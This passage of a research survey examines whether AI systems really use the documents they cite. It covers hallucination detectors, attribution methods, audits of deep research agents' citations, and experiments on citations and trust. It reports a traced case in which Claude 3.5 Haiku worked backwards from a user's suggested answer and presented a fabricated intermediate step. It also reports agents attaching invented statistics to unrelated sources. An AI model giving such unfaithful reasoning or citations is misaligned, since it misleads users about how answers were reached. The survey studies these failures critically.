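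Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, showed that most of this performance comes from the mix of tasks in the dataset. Their results for Llama-2-7B, using the other version of ReDeEP, were:

| Task | Responses with a hallucination | ReDeEP's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Writing text from structured data | 86% | 0.40 |
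| Answering questions | 52% | 0.64 |
| Summarising news | 46% | 0.58 |
| All three together | | 0.73 |

A rule that labelled all responses in the structured-data task as hallucinations, and no others, scored 0.71 overall. ReDeEP can therefore do well on the whole dataset largely by recognising which task a response comes from. It did worse than guessing within the structured-data task. It also scored only 0.50 on another dataset when its settings were chosen on RAGTruth.

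#### Newer versions

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) point out in *LUMINA* that Sun and colleagues had shown their scores were related to hallucinations, but not that the scores measured how much the model used its documents. LUMINA measures context use by replacing the retrieved documents with random ones and comparing the model's next-word probabilities. It measures stored knowledge by how late in its layers the model settles on the word it outputs.

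Yeh and colleagues then tested four predictions, including that the knowledge score should be higher when the model has no documents. Every prediction held in all four models. But each test covered more than 65,000 tokens, so even a small average difference would pass the test, and the scores could still be wrong about an individual answer.

LUMINA reached AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 on the HalluRAG dataset, where ReDeEP reached 0.68 to 0.79. Their AUCs were much closer on RAGTruth. LUMINA also used newer models, including Llama 4, to score responses written by GPT-4 and others. These scores can help find hallucinations, but they measure how the scoring model reacts to the text, so they can't show how GPT-4 produced it.

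Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, found evidence against ReDeEP's central idea. They had two Llama 3 models write reports from up to 15 documents. Feed-forward layers were more active, on average, when the models wrote correct citations than when they wrote incorrect ones. The researchers suggest that stored knowledge can confirm what a document says, in which case heavy use of that knowledge isn't a sign that the model ignored the document.

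Their detector reached an AUC of 0.74 on the 8-billion-parameter model, but only about a third of the citations it flagged were wrong. Both it and ReDeEP look for unsupported statements, so neither would flag a model that correctly recalled "Berlin" from memory and cited a document that says the same.

### Tracing answer words to documents

Internal measurements can also replace the model's own citations. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-step method for doing this.

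The software first calculates the probability of each word in a finished answer with and without the documents, and keeps the words for which the documents made a large difference. For each of these, it finds the word the model would most likely have produced without the documents. It then calculates how strongly a small change in each document token would shift the relative probability of the two words, and cites the documents containing the most influential tokens.

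In one example, a model wrote that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms, and cited a document about security systems. But according to the document, the code stops the siren after it has gone off. The internal method found no document that had influenced the sentence and gave no citation. A separate program, which checks whether a source supports a statement, wrongly accepted the model's citation. In another run, the model wrote that a password can cancel the alarm, and the internal method correctly cited the same document.

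Qi and colleagues used open-ended questions to compare the method with the citations that two 7-billion-parameter models wrote themselves. On a combined measure of precision and completeness, the method scored 45.6 with Zephyr, compared with 30.6 for the model's own citations. With Llama 2, the scores were 27.6 and 26.0, and the method's citations were more complete but less precise than the model's own. The same support-checking program judged the citations, so these scores measure how often the cited documents supported the answer, not whether they influenced it.

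The method's first step has the same weakness as deleting documents, because it drops any word the model would have written anyway, even if the model read that word from a document.

#### The dispute over attention

A way to trace an answer that takes less computation is to check which document tokens the attention heads weighted most. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace showed that they could often substitute very different attention weights with almost no change in a model's prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a model might not be able to learn weights that were chosen separately for each example. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. Both papers studied text classifiers much smaller than today's language models.

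An attention head can also attend strongly to a token that contains no evidence. Dassen and colleagues describe heads attending to the first token of the input, which seems to help the model combine information. They found more of this attention when citations were correct, so a tool that treated attention as evidence of a source would credit the first token, which has no content.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that raw attention identifies influential sources well in some models and very badly in others. Its method, AT2, deletes random parts of many inputs, records how the output changes, and learns which attention heads predict those changes. After that, it needs only the attention from a single run, whereas deleting each of a document's m parts in turn takes m + 1 runs (*Jevidence*, 2026). AT2 makes attention useful by checking it against influence, but it inherits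 deletion's problem of missing repeated facts.

Turning such scores into a yes-or-no label can also count a passage as used when its effect is tiny. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts an existing deletion method by labelling a passage as used if it accounts for at least an average share of the total effect. If deleting even one passage makes the answer slightly less likely, at least one passage will meet this threshold, however small its effect.

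### Checking the measures against known sources

Researchers can test whether any of these signals identifies the source of an answer only in cases where they already know the source. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, created such cases by replacing a date or other number throughout the retrieved passages. If the model still gave the original number, they classified the claim as coming from the model's memory.

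Between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the classifiable claims came from memory, depending on the model. The four largest of the six models attached citations to 89 to 100 percent of these claims. For Qwen2.5-14B, the share from memory rose from 8.5 percent when the false date was 2 to 5 years off to 17.6 percent when it was 120 to 200 years off.

An earlier version of the experiment left the passage titles unchanged, so a model could still read "2016" in a heading after the researchers altered the text below it. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. Other experiments that plant false facts in documents could have the same flaw.

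Abbas and colleagues then compared ten measures for picking out the claims from memory. These were their average AUCs across the six models:

| Measure | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's certainty at the disputed number, with and without documents | 0.79 |
| Similar comparisons over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| Removing one passage at a time | about 0.61 |
| Checking whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |

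Using the best measure requires knowing which number is in dispute. When the researchers scanned every number in the answer instead, the AUC for one model fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

It also measures what a model could recall, which may differ from what it did recall. Qwen2.5-7B could state 220 of the tested values without any documents, but still followed the altered passage for 191 of them. Among these 220, the AUC was only 0.65. Measurements taken with the documents already in the input were no better than guessing in five of the six models, because a supporting document makes a recalled answer and a copied one look alike. Abbas and colleagues tested only output probabilities, so methods that read attention or activations might do better.

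They also worked out when it would be worth warning readers about suspect citations. If missing one is c times as costly as a false alarm, a warning system helps only when:

share of warnings that are right > 1 / (1 + c)

If a missed case and a false warning are equally harmful, warnings reduce the total harm only when more than half of them are right, and the best result was 45 percent. If a missed case is three times as harmful as a false warning, the threshold falls to 25 percent, and warnings reduced the total harm for three of the six models.

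### A model that worked backwards

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied a more detailed method, *circuit tracing*, to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In circuit tracing, researchers build a simplified copy of the model from parts that people can interpret, then trace which parts contributed to the next word. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, which it could not easily calculate. The prompt included the user's own answer, 4.

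Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. The trace showed that the 0.8 came partly from the user's suggested answer, 4. The model had worked backwards from that answer to a cosine that would produce it, then presented the cosine as a step in a calculation. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.76, and 5 × 0.76 = 3.8, which rounds down to 3.

A hint test could have shown that the user's suggestion changed the answer, but not at which step it entered. However, the simplified copy only approximates the real model, and the researchers said they got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One traced example also can't show how often models do this.

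### A signal that the model doesn't act on

Agents may collect information they don't need because they call tools too readily. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, such as simple sums.

The researchers had each model attempt every task without tools, and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts this label from the model's activations just before it starts to write. On new tasks, the probe reached AUCs of 0.89 to 0.96. It also worked among tasks of the same difficulty level, so it wasn't just separating easy tasks from hard ones.

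The activations therefore contained good information about whether a tool was needed, but the models' behaviour didn't reflect it. Asking a model to reason about the question first didn't reliably help. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1 to 47.9 percent, because it described a plan to call a tool but then failed to produce a valid call.

A general objection to probes is that information a researcher can read in an activation may have no effect on what the model does. A probe that finds a document's contents inside a model shows that the model processed the document, but not that it used the document in its answer. Researchers usually address this by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes too, as in patching.

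In this study, the researchers used the signal without changing any activations. When the probe predicted that no tool was necessary, their software started the model's response with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it started with a sentence saying that a tool was needed. Tool calls fell by 38 percent on average, and accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points. The best alternative with similar accuracy cut calls by only 4.2 percent. These results show that the signal is useful to a developer, but not that the model uses it unaided.

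### Small models and closed models

Most studies that trace answers to retrieved documents use open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The rhyming and tool experiments show that patching works at 32 billion parameters and probing at 70 billion, but those experiments did not measure whether an answer came from a document.

Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. In Abbas and colleagues' study, the share of claims from memory rose from 1.2 percent in the smallest Qwen model to 13.3 percent in the largest. In about a quarter of the largest model's cases, the answer gave both the altered number and the original, with an objection that the source seemed wrong. Smaller models almost never produced such answers. Dassen and colleagues found that the internal pattern behind correct citations also differed between models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

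Developers of closed models can make these measurements, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outside researchers usually can't repeat them, because they have no access to the activations and often can't see the full output probabilities either.

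## Audits of the sources in AI research reports

A reader of an AI research report can check whether each listed source exists and supports the sentence that cites it, even without access to the model. Auditors do this for hundreds of reports at a time. Many of the reports come from *deep research agents*, which run many searches and then write a long report with citations.

### From pages found to sentences supported

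An agent's searches usually find more pages than the product lists beside the report. The text cites only some of the listed pages, and only some of the cited pages support the sentences that cite them. Outsiders often can't tell how many pages the searches found because, as *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cautions, the displayed citations are not a complete record of what a system retrieved.

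Suppose an agent's searches find 12 pages and the product lists five of them, A to E. The report makes four statements. An auditor first records which sources each statement cites:

| Statement | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cited | | | | |
| 2 | cited | cited | | | |
| 3 | | | cited | | |
| 4 | | | | cited | |

The auditor then reads all five sources and records which statements each one supports, whether or not the statement cites it:

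| Statement | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | supports | | | | supports |
| 2 | | supports | | | |
| 3 | | | | | |
| 4 | | | | | supports |

The counts are therefore 12 sources found, five listed, four cited and two (A and B) that support a statement citing them. One of the five listed sources is uncited (20 percent), and one of the four statements has no support in any listed source (25 percent). Comparing the two tables gives two more measures:

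citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations = 2/5 = 40%

citation thoroughness = citations whose source supports the statement / all supporting pairs = 2/4 = 50%

Source E supports more statements than any other, yet it is the only source the report doesn't cite. Statement 4 counts as supported because of E, but the report attributes it to D, which contains nothing to support it.

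### DeepTRACE

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built both tables for the answers of nine public systems: three ordinary AI search engines, GPT-5 with web search, and five deep research agents. Each system answered 303 questions. Of these, 168 were about debated issues, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The results are from 27 August 2025.

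A language model split each answer into statements, marked the ones relevant to the question, and judged whether each listed source supported each statement. This took about 80,000 judgements. The audit has eight measures, including the four in the example. The fifth measure is the smallest share of the listed sources that together support every supported statement. In the example, B and E are enough, so the figure is 40 percent. The other three concern the text itself, such as whether an answer to a debate question gives only one side.

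| System | Sources listed per answer | Listed but uncited | Relevant statements without support | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 18.3 | 0% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 57.2 | 66.3% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 33.2 | 14.5% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 32.6% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 7.7 | 57.5% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
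| GPT-5 web search | 13.5 | 51.7% | 58.9% | 31.4% |

(The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3 percent.)

A long list of sources did not mean that a product's statements were well supported. YouChat listed the most sources by far, but it left two-thirds of them uncited, and three-quarters of its relevant statements had no support in any listed source. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues write that uncited links create "a false impression of validation", though the audit measured sources, not readers' trust. GPT-5's citations were much more accurate in deep research mode than in ordinary web search, so citation accuracy depends on how a product searches and writes as well as on the model it uses.

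Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and 0.2 citations per statement, or about six citations per report. At 58 percent accuracy, three or four of those citations supported their statements. But only about seven statements per report were relevant, and if 97.5 percent of those had no support, only about one report in six would contain a supported relevant statement. The accurate citations could belong to statements classed as irrelevant, but according to the judge's instructions, sentences with citations are almost always relevant. GPT-5 Deep Research also scored exactly 87.5 percent on three separate measures, an unlikely coincidence for averages over hundreds of questions. The broad finding that many statements lacked support is more reliable than the exact percentages or the ranking.

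### Real papers attached to the wrong claims

A simpler audit checks only whether the cited sources exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten models and agents from 2025. Between 5 and 18 percent of the addresses didn't open, depending on the system. Between 3 and 13 percent also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, which suggests that the models made them up, although the archive is missing some real pages too. When the researchers gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1 percent.

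A link checker can't catch a citation to a real paper that has nothing to do with the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gives an example in which a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine had stayed about 91 percent effective and cited a journal article by its database number. The number belonged to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the model had named the correct trial in its text.

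Jeong gave three models with downloadable weights unsolved biomedical questions and access to ten research databases, then checked the 4,863 citations they produced. Only about 0.7 percent were to sources that don't exist. But a language model that read the titles and abstracts judged that 15.9 percent of the real sources didn't support the claims they were cited for. A second model put the figure at 10.6 percent.

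The first judge found full support for only 37 percent of the real citations and partial support for 47 percent. Partial support can mean anything from a missing detail to a serious overstatement, so whether it is counted as a failure affects the result more than which judge is used. The overall figure also mainly reflects one model, DeepSeek-V4, which produced 72 percent of the real citations and had the lowest error rate, at 13.1 percent, compared with 20.2 percent for Qwen3.6.

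Searching before answering seems to reduce the problem. In *MagTrace* (2026), which tested claims about magnetic materials, 17 percent of the abstracts a model cited from memory contradicted the claim. When the system searched the literature first, 5 to 7 percent did.

### Where a report loses its support

In many deep research systems, a searcher agent condenses web pages, a researcher agent turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator agent writes the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced unsupported sentences back through three open-source systems of this kind. They needed the systems' internal logs, which outsiders can't get from most commercial products.

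Their method first compares a sentence in the final report with the material the orchestrator received. The orchestrator is at fault if it made the statement up, relied on material that had no citation, dropped the citation, or kept too few of the citations needed. If it did none of these, the method repeats the test on the agent that supplied the material, and continues until it finds an error or reaches the original web page.

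On 20 research tasks, Nvidia's AI-Q gave adequate citations for 58.7 percent of the sentences that needed them, compared with 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 7.1 percent for TrajectoryKit. The method attributed 84.7 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. About 31 percent of all of AI-Q's errors were made-up statements. The rest were citation mistakes, where the system had material for the statement but didn't pass on an adequate citation. In TrajectoryKit, which used a much smaller model, 95 percent of the errors were made-up content, often a precise statistic attached to a source that doesn't contain it.

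The figure of 84.7 percent may make the orchestrator look worse than it is, because the method works backwards and stops at the first agent it finds at fault. If a researcher agent invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method blames only the orchestrator. In a separate sample of sentences from each agent, AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8 percent and its orchestrator in 30.9 percent, although many of the researcher's sentences never reach a report.

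Short extracts from a single page were much more reliable, and only 3.8 percent contained mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving AI-Q's orchestrator these extracts instead of the researcher's notes. In a separate test, they told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. On 50 tasks, each change raised the share of adequately cited sentences from about 65 to 70 percent without lowering the quality of the reports. Each of these figures has a standard error of three to four points, so some of the gain could be due to chance.

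### Sources found but not cited

In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) recorded both what two agents' searches returned and what their reports cited. One agent used an OpenAI model and the other an Anthropic model. Each wrote 18 reports comparing Microsoft and Alphabet.

| Average per report | OpenAI agent | Anthropic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Search queries | 14 | 11 |
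| Source records returned | 99 | 105 |
| Different sources cited | 7 | 35 |

The same page can appear in several records, so the number of different pages found was probably smaller. Even so, two agents received about the same number of search results but cited very different numbers of sources. The OpenAI agent opened documents and searched within them, and 94 percent of its citations went to the same nine documents, mostly company filings. The Anthropic agent cited five times as many sources without opening any pages, using only the contents of the search results. The number of cited sources is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent read. This was one task on one day, and Sharma and Suchdev didn't check whether the sources supported the reports.

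The counts don't shrink at every step either. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examined a tool that retrieved a median of 249 passages per report. For half of the queries, the report cited more publications than the tool's main search had found relevant. Across all queries, the number of publications cited was unrelated to the number found relevant.

#### Evidence that comes early or often

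*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 100 questions chosen because they tend to cause errors, and found that agents seem to favour evidence they find early or repeatedly. The researchers reconstructed each agent's searches from what its web interface displayed, then grouped the retrieved passages by topic. They counted a group as used if any passage in it supported something the agent wrote.

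The agents used far fewer passages from later searches, even though the results tended to become more relevant. Among the most relevant groups of passages, the agents ignored 83.6 percent of the small ones and 74.4 percent of the large ones. All six agents were more likely to ignore small groups. Skipping a fact that appears only once matters more than skipping a duplicate, because the agent has no other copy to use.

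Later searches may mostly confirm what an agent already knows, which would be an innocent explanation for the result on early evidence. The result on repetition may partly come from the way Zhan and colleagues counted. If an agent picked passages at random, with a 10 percent chance of using each one, it would use at least one passage from a group of four 34 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a group of one. Large groups would therefore look favoured even if the agent had no preference for repetition.

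A report's choice of sources can also mislead readers even when every citation is accurate. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave two small models a fixed set of medical studies for each of 200 questions and changed only the order of the studies. It scored each study from −1 to 1 according to which side it supported. Putting one side's studies first instead of the other's changed the average score of the studies the models read by 0.24. A citation audit would miss this because it checks a report's sentences against the sources cited, not the ones left out. In an example from Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, GPT-5 Deep Research argued mainly for a ban on bottled water when asked why it should be banned, and mainly against a ban when asked why it shouldn't.

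### AI judges, blocked pages and changing products

Most of these audits rely on a language model to decide whether a source supports a sentence, and checks against human judgement have been small. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared 100 of their 80,000 judgements with human ones and found a correlation of 0.62. Hirsch and colleagues' method chose the same label as people for 76 percent of 50 sentences. The language models Jeong used as judges agreed with each other much more than with people who weren't medical experts, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that both are right.

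A judge's mistakes matter most when a system cites well. Suppose 95 percent of a system's citations are accurate and the judge is wrong about one citation in ten, whether or not the source supports the claim. The judge will approve 90 percent of the accurate citations and 10 percent of the inaccurate ones, so the audit will measure the system's accuracy at 86 percent and report nearly three times as many inaccurate citations as there are.

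Auditors also can't read every page. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' software failed to open about 15 percent of the listed addresses, some of them behind paywalls, so the researchers left those sources out of the calculations that needed the full text. In one of Rao and colleagues' datasets, websites blocked the checking software from 7 to 17 percent of addresses, mostly at academic publishers. Nearly all the blocked pages that the researchers tried in a real browser worked. Jeong's first check counted temporary database failures as missing papers, which overstated the number of invented citations more than tenfold. *CompareDR* (2026) handles unreadable sources better by having its judge label a claim "insufficient material" when it can't read enough of the source.

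Audits also go out of date quickly. Companies have since replaced several of the models that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues and Rao and colleagues tested, so the percentages in those audits describe products from 2025. Even for a single product, the result can depend on which draft an auditor checks. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that sources supported 72 to 76 percent of the cited claims in first drafts by Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, but only 8 to 16 percent after the researchers asked it to reflect on its report and revise it. Other agents' citations usually got worse too, but by much less.

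### Support without influence

An uncited source may still have affected the report. The agent may have read it and rightly rejected it as outdated, or used it to find a better source. Unless the product shows its searches, an outsider can't tell whether the agent did either of these or never opened the page.

A citation may pass the audit even if the source had no influence on the sentence, since models often attach citations to claims they produced from memory. A high score for citation accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model used the sources it cites (citation faithfulness).

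Jeong also ran the models without access to the research databases, which gives some evidence of whether the searches influenced the answers. GPT-5.5 met the standard for a good answer on 59.6 percent of the hardest questions with the databases and 55.6 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. On a larger set of questions, GLM-5.1 scored 26.6 percent with them and 30.8 percent without. The searches may have changed individual answers but had no clear effect on the overall scores, and checking the citations could not have revealed that.

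## Experiments on confidence, fairness and trust

Few experiments isolate false legitimacy by varying only what people know about the information collected, but many come close. In those that come close, participants made decisions, lived with the results of someone else's decision, or read answers from an AI system.

### Confidence among people making decisions

In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, Oskamp (1965) gave 32 people the life story of a young man in four instalments. Eight were clinical psychologists and the others psychology students. The first instalment contained a few basic facts, and the later ones covered his childhood, his education, and his time in the army and after. After each instalment, the participants answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes and said how confident they were. Guessing would get 20 percent right.

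| Instalment | Answers right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| First | 26% | 33% |
| Second | 23% | 39% |
| Third | 28% | 46% |
| Fourth | 28% | 53% |

Confidence rose by 20 percentage points, while accuracy rose by 2, which could be due to chance. But the participants did use the new material, and changed about eight of their 25 answers even after the last instalment. Oskamp's study is therefore about information that people used without benefit, and is only indirect evidence about information that had no effect on decisions.

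In *Effects of Amount of Information on Judgment Accuracy and Confidence*, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) asked people to predict the results of American college football games and gave them more and more statistics. Confidence again increased more than accuracy. The researchers suggest that people don't allow for how little of the extra information they can use effectively.

Waiting for information can also give it an influence it wouldn't otherwise have. In *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information* (1998), Bastardi and Shafir asked students to decide on a mortgage application from someone with a good job and a solid credit history. One group learned that the applicant had an unpaid debt of $5,000, and 71 percent of them refused the loan. A second group read that the debt was either $5,000 or $25,000 and that they could wait a day to find out. Most waited. When they learned it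 was $5,000, they had the same facts as the first group, but only 21 percent of the second group refused the loan.

Redelmeier, Shafir and Aujla (2001) found the same effect among medical staff in *The Beguiling Pursuit of More Information*. They asked 171 dialysis nurses whether they would donate a kidney to a relative. Of those who knew from the start that they were a suitable donor, 44 percent said yes, compared with 65 percent of those who first had to decide whether to take a compatibility test and then learned that they were suitable. An agency that delays a decision to get one more report may therefore give that report too much weight rather than ignore it.

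In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013), students predicted other students' grades from their background and previous grades, and in some cases from an interview as well. Some interviewees secretly chose their answers by a rule based on the letters in each question, so the answers were effectively random. The interviewers formed their impressions just as confidently as after honest interviews. Interviews also made the predictions worse, lowering their correlation with actual grades from 0.61 to 0.31.

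In another of their studies, people who had read about the different kinds of interview said they would rather have a random interview than none. This is closer to false legitimacy, because the participants valued collecting information they had reason to think was worthless. But in the prediction task, the random answers did affect the decision, and the interviewers would have done better to ignore them.

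### Being heard after the decision

People affected by a decision may care about being heard even if it changes nothing. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* with 179 undergraduates who had to meet a work target. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target. Others could give it only afterwards, when it could no longer change the target, and the rest had no chance to speak.

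Students who spoke before the decision considered the procedure fairest, but those who spoke after it still considered the procedure fairer than did those who never spoke. Nothing the late speakers said could change the decision, so influence over the result can't explain why they considered the procedure fairer.

This is among the best evidence that unused information can make a decision more acceptable, but it is debatable whether the added legitimacy is false. The experimenter didn't trick the students into thinking their opinion would count. Lind and colleagues argue that people value being heard partly for its own sake, for example as a sign of respect. If so, a procedure that lets people speak is better in one way, even if it produces the same result. This defence doesn't apply to an agency that lets applicants believe their answers count when they don't.

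#### When people find out that nobody listened

The benefit of being heard seems to depend on believing that someone paid attention. Tyler (1987), in *Conditions Leading to Value-Expressive Effects in Judgments of Procedural Justice*, studied Chicago residents who had dealt with the police or the courts. Being able to state their case made the procedure seem fairer to them, even when they felt they had little control over the decision, but only if they thought the authorities had considered their views.

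Asking for people's views can backfire. Folger, Rosenfield and colleagues (1979) described a "frustration effect" in *Effects of "Voice" and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity*. Among people who received a poor outcome and learned that others also thought it unfair, those who had been able to give their views were less satisfied than those who hadn't.

De Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012) surveyed 137 employees of a healthcare organisation for *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting*. Employees spoke up less if they thought their managers asked for opinions without intending to consider them, and speaking up less was associated with more conflict in their teams. A survey like this can't establish which came first, and conflict may also make people more cynical about their managers.

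These findings suggest that an organisation can gain legitimacy from input it ignores, but may lose that legitimacy once people find out. They also fit the Australian Ombudsman's finding that the aged care algorithm, which doesn't use assessors' notes, had undermined public confidence.

### Citations and trust in AI answers

For readers of AI answers, a list of citations is the equivalent of a thick file. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. For some participants, the links came from other people's questions and so were unrelated to the answer.

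Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Four additional citations therefore made almost no difference.

The chatbot wrote each answer before software searched Google for pages that matched it, so none of the citations, including the relevant ones, had affected the answers. Every cited answer was a case of post-rationalization by design, but the citations still added trust. A relevant source found afterwards can be a good reason to trust an answer, because it may show that the answer is correct.

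Random citations give a reader no good reason to trust an answer. Ding and colleagues conclude that they raise trust anyway, but their numbers only weakly support this. In their analysis, relevant citations added 0.39 points and making them random took away 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13 over an answer with no citations. Judging by the size of the groups, the standard error of that gain is roughly 0.1, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if ten people had given them, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

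The paper's only direct comparison between random citations and no citations is limited to random citations that participants had checked. Answers with these citations scored 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

#### Invented references

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that provides better evidence. It showed 4,927 people, representative of US adults, AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. The text came from Google's AI summaries and was the same with or without references. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

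Adding references raised trust and made people more willing to share the answers. Broken or invented references had no detectably different effect from valid ones. Each person shown references could see both kinds, so differences between people can't explain the result. An invented source can't have influenced an answer, so any trust it added is false legitimacy.

The effect was statistically clear for only three of the nine questions, those on jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police, and inflation. People may already have had firm views on subjects such as gun control, or the samples for individual questions may have been too small to detect an effect. References raised trust more among people without a college degree.

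In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found less of an effect in an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used AI. Each person looked at a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some answers had source icons underneath, but people did not trust these significantly more than answers with no indicator.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. Li and Aral used working links and political or social questions, while Warren and colleagues used a static image and more practical questions. Warren and colleagues also had each participant judge only one answer, which makes small effects harder to detect.

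When the researchers then told participants whether the answer was right, correctness affected trust far more than the type of indicator, which no longer had a clear effect. False legitimacy may therefore be weaker when people soon find out whether an answer was right, as with a calculation they can check. It could last much longer for a benefits decision or a report on a disputed subject.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users. One said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research."

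#### Explanations with no content

An explanation can also win trust without showing how a system reached its result. The idea goes back to an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, in which someone asked to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the person had only a few pages to copy, 60 percent of people agreed with no reason given, 93 percent with the empty reason "because I have to make copies", and 94 percent with a real reason. When the person had many pages, the empty reason didn't help.

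In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) used software to give 30 people diet recommendations with a real explanation, an empty one or none. Trust was similar with real and empty explanations. But with about ten people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

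Li and Aral's experiment included a similar comparison with many more people. Some participants saw Google's general description of how its AI search works, which did not explain how it had produced the particular answer. The description had no effect on trust on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI.

Empty explanations can also reduce trust when people can see that they make no sense. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System Accuracy in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Nourani and colleagues showed people an image classifier that highlighted parts of each picture to explain its decision. When the highlighted parts had little to do with the picture's subject, people underestimated the system's accuracy. A random citation is less likely to have this effect, because readers can't tell it from a relevant one without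 opening it.

### Do people prefer answers with more citations?

Trust ratings ask people for an opinion, whereas votes show which answer they chose. On the website studied by Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, people put their own questions to two anonymous AI search systems and voted for the better answer. The researchers collected about 12,000 votes. They used a standard model of paired choices, in which the chance that a user prefers answer A to an otherwise equal answer B is:

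chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × d))

Here d is A's normalised lead on a feature such as the number of citations, and β measures how strongly that feature predicts votes. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. β was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. An answer's chance of winning rises from 50 to about 57 percent with a one-unit lead in either type. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

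Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. A broader answer makes more claims and is likely to have more citations of both kinds, so users may have voted for the breadth. For some of the "irrelevant" citations, the claim also went only slightly beyond the source, so a user could reasonably find the source helpful.

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion about quantity. They analysed researchers' choices between pairs of AI answers to scientific questions, using two datasets. SciArena had 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA had 169 by 31 people with or working towards a PhD. The table shows how much an answer's chance of being chosen changes when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation and the other measured features stay the same.

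| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse citations | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| More citations in total | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| More mismatches between the text and the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 points |

Part of the disagreement comes from what the two studies counted. Hou and colleagues measure diversity by how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources:

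diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

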